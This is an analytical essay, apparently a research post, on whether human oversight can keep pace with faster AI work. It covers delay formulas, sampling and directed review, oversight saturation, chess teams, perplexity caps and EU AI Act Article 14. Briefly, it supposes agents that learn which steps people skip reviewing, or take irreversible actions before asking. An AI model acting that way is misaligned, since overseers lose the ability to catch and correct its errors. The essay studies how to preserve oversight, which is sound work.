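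The two findings affect the argument differently. If AI is less capable than benchmarks suggest, overseers fall behind later, but a given interface gain still delays this by the same amount of time. If real capabilities also grow more slowly, every interface gain lasts longer. With a doubling time of two years, a tenfold gain would last more than six and a half years. Four months of data is too little to establish such a doubling time, but it is a good reason not to infer doubling times for everyday work from benchmarks.

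### Speed, volume and difficulty

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system can complete with a given chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon at 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time at four months. A blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the calculation in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the delay formula doesn't depend on them.

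Putting a time horizon's doubling time straight into the formula would still be a mistake. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that time horizons measure the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent runs or how much it produces. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The formula best fits an overseer who has too much volume to check, such as a thousand one-hour problems. A company can also divide these problems among many reviewers. But the volume of output can exaggerate how much needs judging. In a July note, Kwa suggests that AI might use more than twice as much code as a person for the same function, and that some of the new code might be worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code (METR, 2026). Nobody would have bothered to write such low-value code before, and a mistake in it may matter little.

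Faster agents weaken oversight by making human review a larger share of the time each change takes. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Suppose an agent takes two hours to make a change and a developer takes twenty minutes to review it. Her review is then 14% of the total time. After four doublings in the agent's speed, the agent takes seven and a half minutes and her review is 73% of the total. She has no more to review per change than before, but her employer has a much stronger reason to stop waiting for her. The delay formula also applies here. If an interface makes her $k$ times faster, her review starts to take longer than the agent's work $D \log_2 k$ later than it otherwise would.

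Difficulty is worse for the overseer, because a company can't easily divide one long, connected task among many reviewers. If she can't follow the work at all, making her faster doesn't help. But the results of difficult work aren't always hard to check, as computer-checked proofs show.

### Whether every step needs a judge

The derivation also assumes that an overseer's work grows in proportion to the AI's, which is often roughly true today. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, which found that 68% run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes and 74% rely mainly on people to evaluate the results. If those systems took twice as many steps and kept the same limit, people would have to intervene twice as many times.

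Other arrangements need fewer decisions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person in the loop may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch the work, inspect the finished result or investigate a failure. Each role brings its own workload and delay. If review time grows only as the power $a$ of the amount of work, the delay becomes

$$\frac{D}{a}\log_2 k$$

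When $a = 1$, this is the original formula. If review time grows as the square root of the work, so that four times the work takes twice as long to review, then $a = 1/2$ and a tenfold gain gives the overseer 40 months instead of 20. If a single formal statement covers any amount of code, then $a = 0$ and the overseer never falls behind on that code.

But fewer decisions let more mistakes through. Someone who approves a plan can't catch a wrong value that the agent later passes to a tool. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that if an agent does something irreversible before it asks, the person is only being notified and has no control.

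Random sampling also reduces the work. A reviewer can estimate what percentage of an agent's changes are faulty, to within about five points, by checking roughly 400 of them, whether the agent has made ten thousand changes or ten million. She could therefore monitor average quality indefinitely without working any faster. But a sample that small is unlikely to catch rare disasters. If one change in a million would expose every customer's account, a sample of 400 has a 0.04% chance of including one. She would need to review about three million changes to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

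Directed sampling does better if the method for choosing what to review is reliable. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) proposes estimating where errors enter a chain of AI systems and assigning limited human review where it would help most. The method has worked only on synthetic data, with errors that occur independently and agents that don't adapt to the checks. Real agents may repeat the same misunderstanding in many places, or learn which steps people don't review.

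The choice of AI system can matter as much as the interface. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work but 29.6% of the other's to reach 76% reliability. Switching to the second system would let the same reviewers cover about a third more work. If AI speed doubles every six months, that would offset nearly two and a half months of growth, slightly more than a perfect interface would for someone who spends 20% of her time on input and output.

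### Whether oversight capacity can compound too

All these gains happen once. The outlook changes if capacity itself keeps growing. If it doubles every $H$ months while the work doubles every $D$, an additional one-time gain buys

$$\frac{\log_2 k}{1/D - 1/H}$$

months, as long as $H$ is longer than $D$. With capacity doubling every two years and work every six months, a tenfold gain buys about 27 months instead of 20. If capacity doubles at least as fast as the work, an overseer who is keeping up now can keep up indefinitely.

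Hiring can't do that for long. A team of ten that doubled every six months would have more than 10,000 members after five years, and a team that started with one overseer and grew at the same rate would outnumber the world's population in under 17 years. Cotra makes the related point that AI has to supply a growing share of the labour in AI research because the human workforce can't grow much faster than it used to.

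Oversight work can also grow faster than the number of agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the agents roughly quadruples the pairs whose exchanges might go wrong. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point where agents' activity exceeds what people can review. It warns that reviewers can pass this point long before a failure reveals it, because they keep giving approvals.

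*The CASE Framework* (2026) states the requirement as

$$V_{\text{human}} \times G \ge V_{\text{agents}}$$

where $V$ stands for the variety of behaviour that people can handle or agents can produce, and $G$ is how far tools amplify the people. The framework treats the human term as fixed and the agents' term as growing combinatorially, so $G$ has to keep growing. It would give supervisors structured summaries of what agents intend and how far they have strayed, and have each team supervise its own agents. Spreading the job among existing teams raises capacity, but only until every team has its share.

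AI itself is the only plausible source of a $G$ that doubles every few months. Better models can write better summaries, find more flaws and build the next display, so interfaces improve along with the systems being overseen. This is the best answer to the claim that interface gains are fixed. But the human overseer still thinks at the same speed. If AI tools doubled her capacity every six months for five years, she would handle about a thousand times as much work. She would have to spend about 1.2 seconds on each change that now takes her twenty minutes, or look at one change in a thousand and leave the rest to the tools. Most of the added oversight would therefore be AI systems judging other AI systems.

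Those tools may also improve most slowly where people need help most. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's tests of models on tasks, some of which required judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training can drive rapid gains in mathematics and coding because a computer can check the answers. An overseer can expect similarly rapid gains in tools for the parts of her job that a computer can check, but she can't count on them for deciding whether a feature is worth the risk.

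### Faster brains and uploaded minds

Brain enhancement is more promising than a faster channel because it would speed up the thinking that, by Amdahl's law, limits what a faster channel can gain. The delay formula still applies, though. A treatment that doubled an overseer's speed at every stage of a review would offset six months of growth in AI work. If it took ten years to develop, the work would by then have doubled 20 times, to about a million times its present amount. Enhancement would have to keep improving every few months to match that growth, and an adult's brain is much harder to upgrade than software.

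Uploading, the last step on Buterin's roadmap, is the only proposal that could escape the limit. An upload would be a working copy of a person's brain on a computer. It could run faster on faster hardware, and a company could make a thousand copies of a good reviewer, so review capacity could compound. But nobody knows how to make an upload, and people who weren't uploaded would still be too slow. Some human minds would stay in the loop, but most people would not.

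Even uploaded human brains might not keep pace with AI. They would speed up as computing power grew, but AI systems also gain from better algorithms. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. If better algorithms caused it, an upload that remained a faithful copy of a human brain would miss that gain and fall behind AI systems running on the same chips.

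## Whether delay is worth having and what else could keep people in

An overseer can fall behind and still keep her role. Courts and safety inspectors delay work every day, and people accept the wait because they think it prevents something worse. Overseers get excluded when someone with the power to decide concludes that waiting for them does more harm than good.

Roughly, an employer gains from a review when

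$$f \times d \times L > C$$

where $f$ is the chance that the work is faulty, $d$ the chance that the reviewer catches the fault, $L$ the loss if she doesn't, and $C$ the cost of her pay and the wait. Suppose one change in 100 is faulty, the developer catches half the faults, and each one she misses costs $20,000. Her review is worth $100 per change, so it pays if it costs $60. If the agent improves until only one change in 1,000 is faulty, the same review is worth $10. Even an interface that halved its cost to $30 wouldn't save her place, although the agent had become no faster.

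Hallsworth's *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* cites a paper arguing that paying someone to supervise an AI costs more as the AI becomes more accurate. Presumably people need a stronger incentive to keep checking when they rarely find errors.

The employer also counts only its own losses. If customers bear nine tenths of the $20,000, a review worth $100 in total is worth $10 to the employer, so the employer will drop it too early.

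### A bird inside an aeroplane

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, put the competitive argument to Buterin in 2024, saying he suspected that merging with AI was a "vain hope".

Buterin already assumes competition in his case for merging. He expects that whoever hands every decision to the machines will win, which would leave everyone else with no say even if AI neither killed people nor supported a dictatorship. He would prefer a human superintelligence if one is going to run the world anyway.

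Wiblin first objected that merging would come too late, because dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years and the interfaces would probably take longer. He then argued that a machine built around a bird would fly from New York to London more slowly than a pure machine. A person would slow AI down in the same way, so the pressures that make a company adopt AI would later make it remove the person. Merging could then keep people involved only if somebody banned AI without a person attached, which Wiblin called "a heavy lift".

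Buterin replied that flight is easy to specify, so engineers can improve an aeroplane with almost no social knowledge. He said that success in the world often depends on politics, including deceiving people and seeing through deception, and that human brains evolved for that. He added that AI developers are already building the aeroplane around a bird, because they train their models on text and video that people made.

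His point about politics is stronger. People had to write the text a model was trained on, but that doesn't show that a person has to be involved when it makes a decision. Buterin conceded that competition might push people out later even if they contribute something useful for now.

Earlier in the interview he had suggested another way brain interfaces could help. A large brain-interface industry would have investors and engineers with a commercial reason to argue against AI that is separate from people. Their lobbying could affect the decision about whether to exclude people, even if the implants never made anyone a better overseer.

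### What happened to chess teams

This has already happened in chess. Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 while world champion, tried playing with a program's help the following year. He recalled in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that he had just beaten Veselin Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess, but they drew 3–3 when each had a computer, because the computers cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

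In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any mixture of people and programs. By Kasparov's account, the mixed teams beat even the strongest programs playing alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers, because they were better at getting the machines to look deeply into the right positions.

That edge had largely gone by the late 2010s. Nobody can date its end exactly, because freestyle events became rare, but the programs kept getting stronger and the people didn't. Under the Elo rating system, a player $d$ points weaker than an opponent can expect to score

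$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

points per game. The best programs are now probably at least 700 points stronger than the best people, which leaves a person less than 2% of the points. A partner that much weaker helps only if she can pick out the program's rare bad moves, and she will usually be wrong when she overrules it.

The closest thing to freestyle today is correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may consult programs. Nearly all top-level games end in draws, so any advantage one player still has over another is small and hard to measure.

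Entering the moves contributed almost nothing to the decline. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so specifying one takes roughly 5 bits. In a game with an hour per side, entering 60 moves at two seconds each takes two minutes. Instant entry would have given the person about 3% more time to think.

The teams won in 2005 because of their understanding, but they stopped winning once the programs became strong enough. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess from only the rules and games against itself, played 100 games against the leading program, Stockfish, and won the match without losing a game. At least in chess, machines did not need the human knowledge that Buterin thinks they still build on.

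However, people still play in tournaments because the organisers ban computer help. Players and spectators want to see people compete, so nobody has been excluded for being slower and weaker than a program.

Chess also has an agreed goal and a clear result within hours, and nobody else suffers if a player loses. When a bank changes how customers reset their passwords, someone has to be accountable if money is stolen, and the bank and its customers may disagree about how much inconvenience is reasonable. Better calculation can't settle whose preference should count. That is a reason to keep a person in charge of the requirements even after an agent becomes better at writing and checking the code. It is a weaker reason to have that person approve every change, especially if they are there mainly to take the blame.

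### What two or twenty months could buy

Under the delay formula, a perfect interface gives two extra months to an overseer who spends a fifth of her time on input and output. A tenfold gain gives about 20 months. Buterin asked what people who delay AI are "buying time for", and the same question applies here.

Even a two-month delay can matter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is using the time to improve security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects that include alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six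 weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

But that delay held back a training run, whereas an interface gain holds nothing back and doesn't lead to anyone being assigned to safety work. In two extra months, a company could test its reviewers with planted mistakes. Twenty months would be enough to redesign the reviews and train people for them, but probably not to write a major law from scratch, since the EU's AI Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force.

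Buterin saw some sense in the British government's 2024 approach of building its ability to evaluate models so that it could act competently later. He thought regulating too early could turn people against regulation, though he wasn't sure there would be a clear warning when it was time to regulate.

The value of the delay also depends on how bad exclusion would be. Wiblin could imagine enjoying a life in which AI took care of everything, much as he had enjoyed childhood. Buterin cited people who keep working after making tens of millions of dollars as a sign that many want to matter, not just to be comfortable. Wiblin replied that such people get more than their share of attention, and that many others are happy with a quiet life.

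A faster interface can also do harm if it makes people feel more in control than they are. Suppose the developer now reviews changes containing 100 faults a month and catches half of them. A new interface lets her review twice as much, but she catches only 40% of the faults. If her employer doubles the agent's work because she seems able to keep up, she will catch 80 faults a month instead of 50, which looks like progress, but she will miss 120 instead of 50.

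In the trials with Magentic-UI, people who missed errors with a better display were more confident that the agent was right. Hallsworth suggests this could get worse because a language model can explain and qualify its answers so fluently that it seems to have an internal supervisor, which leads the person to relax. More capacity can also tire people. Hallsworth describes a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers in which those with a lot of AI to oversee reported 12% more mental fatigue.

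### Slowing the machines

Another way to keep people involved is to slow the AI side down. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones. The wait gives people a fixed amount of time to examine the model, but it holds back more progress as development speeds up. It is about 8% of a six-month doubling time and 15% of a three-month one. A company that waits alone may also fall behind its competitors.

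Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed this in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A faster channel wouldn't answer this argument, because it is about comprehension. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, so brain enhancement, if it worked, could also allow for more capable AI.

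To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism has merit until someone specifies a limit and who would check compliance.

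OpenAI's suggested metric is perplexity, which its chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It measures how well a model predicts text, much as Shannon's guessing game did for people, and a lower number means better prediction. If identifying each next token from its predictions takes an average of $H$ bits, the model's perplexity is $2^H$. A model whose predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 8.

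Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and agreed that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. Perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, so a limit would push companies to get more out of that stage. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises these objections and gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which predicted text about equally well but had capability scores of 127 and 149.

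In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much a cap could achieve. Among models that anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as they did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure the figure applies to the leading companies' models. If it does, and if the work to be judged grows in step with capabilities, a six-month doubling time becomes about eleven and a half months. The work would then take 38 months (range 27 to 57) to outgrow a tenfold interface gain, instead of 20.

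A slower pace also stretches the time an overseer has before she falls behind, whereas an interface gain adds a fixed number of months, so the two work well together. But the cap would limit how capable each model is, not how many copies a company runs. The developer could still face 4,500 lines of code a day written by a model below the limit.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easy cheating could be. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues also share the worry that a company that had saved up better training methods could catch up very quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit loosened. They still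 think the cap would be good, because time gained now is worth having unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the delay did good.

Buterin noted in 2024 that nuclear arms control was lucky to have an obvious line to draw, and that AI has none. Perplexity at least provides a number that could be used to draw one, but Kaplan's objections suggest that it would have to be one of several measures.

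### Article 14 and the duty to keep a person in charge

A law can keep people involved without making them faster, by penalizing companies that leave them out. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Breaking the Act's main duties can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Its competitors in the EU face the same duties, so complying puts it at less of a disadvantage.

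The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, Article 14 would not yet bind anyone in December 2026.

Most of the article doesn't strictly put a person in the loop, since a system can go ahead while someone has the means to stop it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies. An ordinary password reset probably isn't high-risk, so the Act would do little to keep the developer in the loop.

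Hallsworth objects that the Act does not address whether overseers will have the skill, attention or motivation they need, or how long they can sustain them. This is partly unfair, because Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and Article 14 warns about people relying too much on a machine's output. But training doesn't keep anyone alert while a machine makes a thousand correct decisions, and skill can fade afterwards.

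He would limit how many AI systems one person supervises, set aside working time without any oversight, and have people regularly practise the tasks the AI has taken over. Regulators could check all three, but a company could comply and still have reviewers who approve everything. Planting mistakes would test reviewers more directly. A regulator could require companies to report what share of the planted mistakes their reviewers catch, and to slow the system down when that share falls too low.
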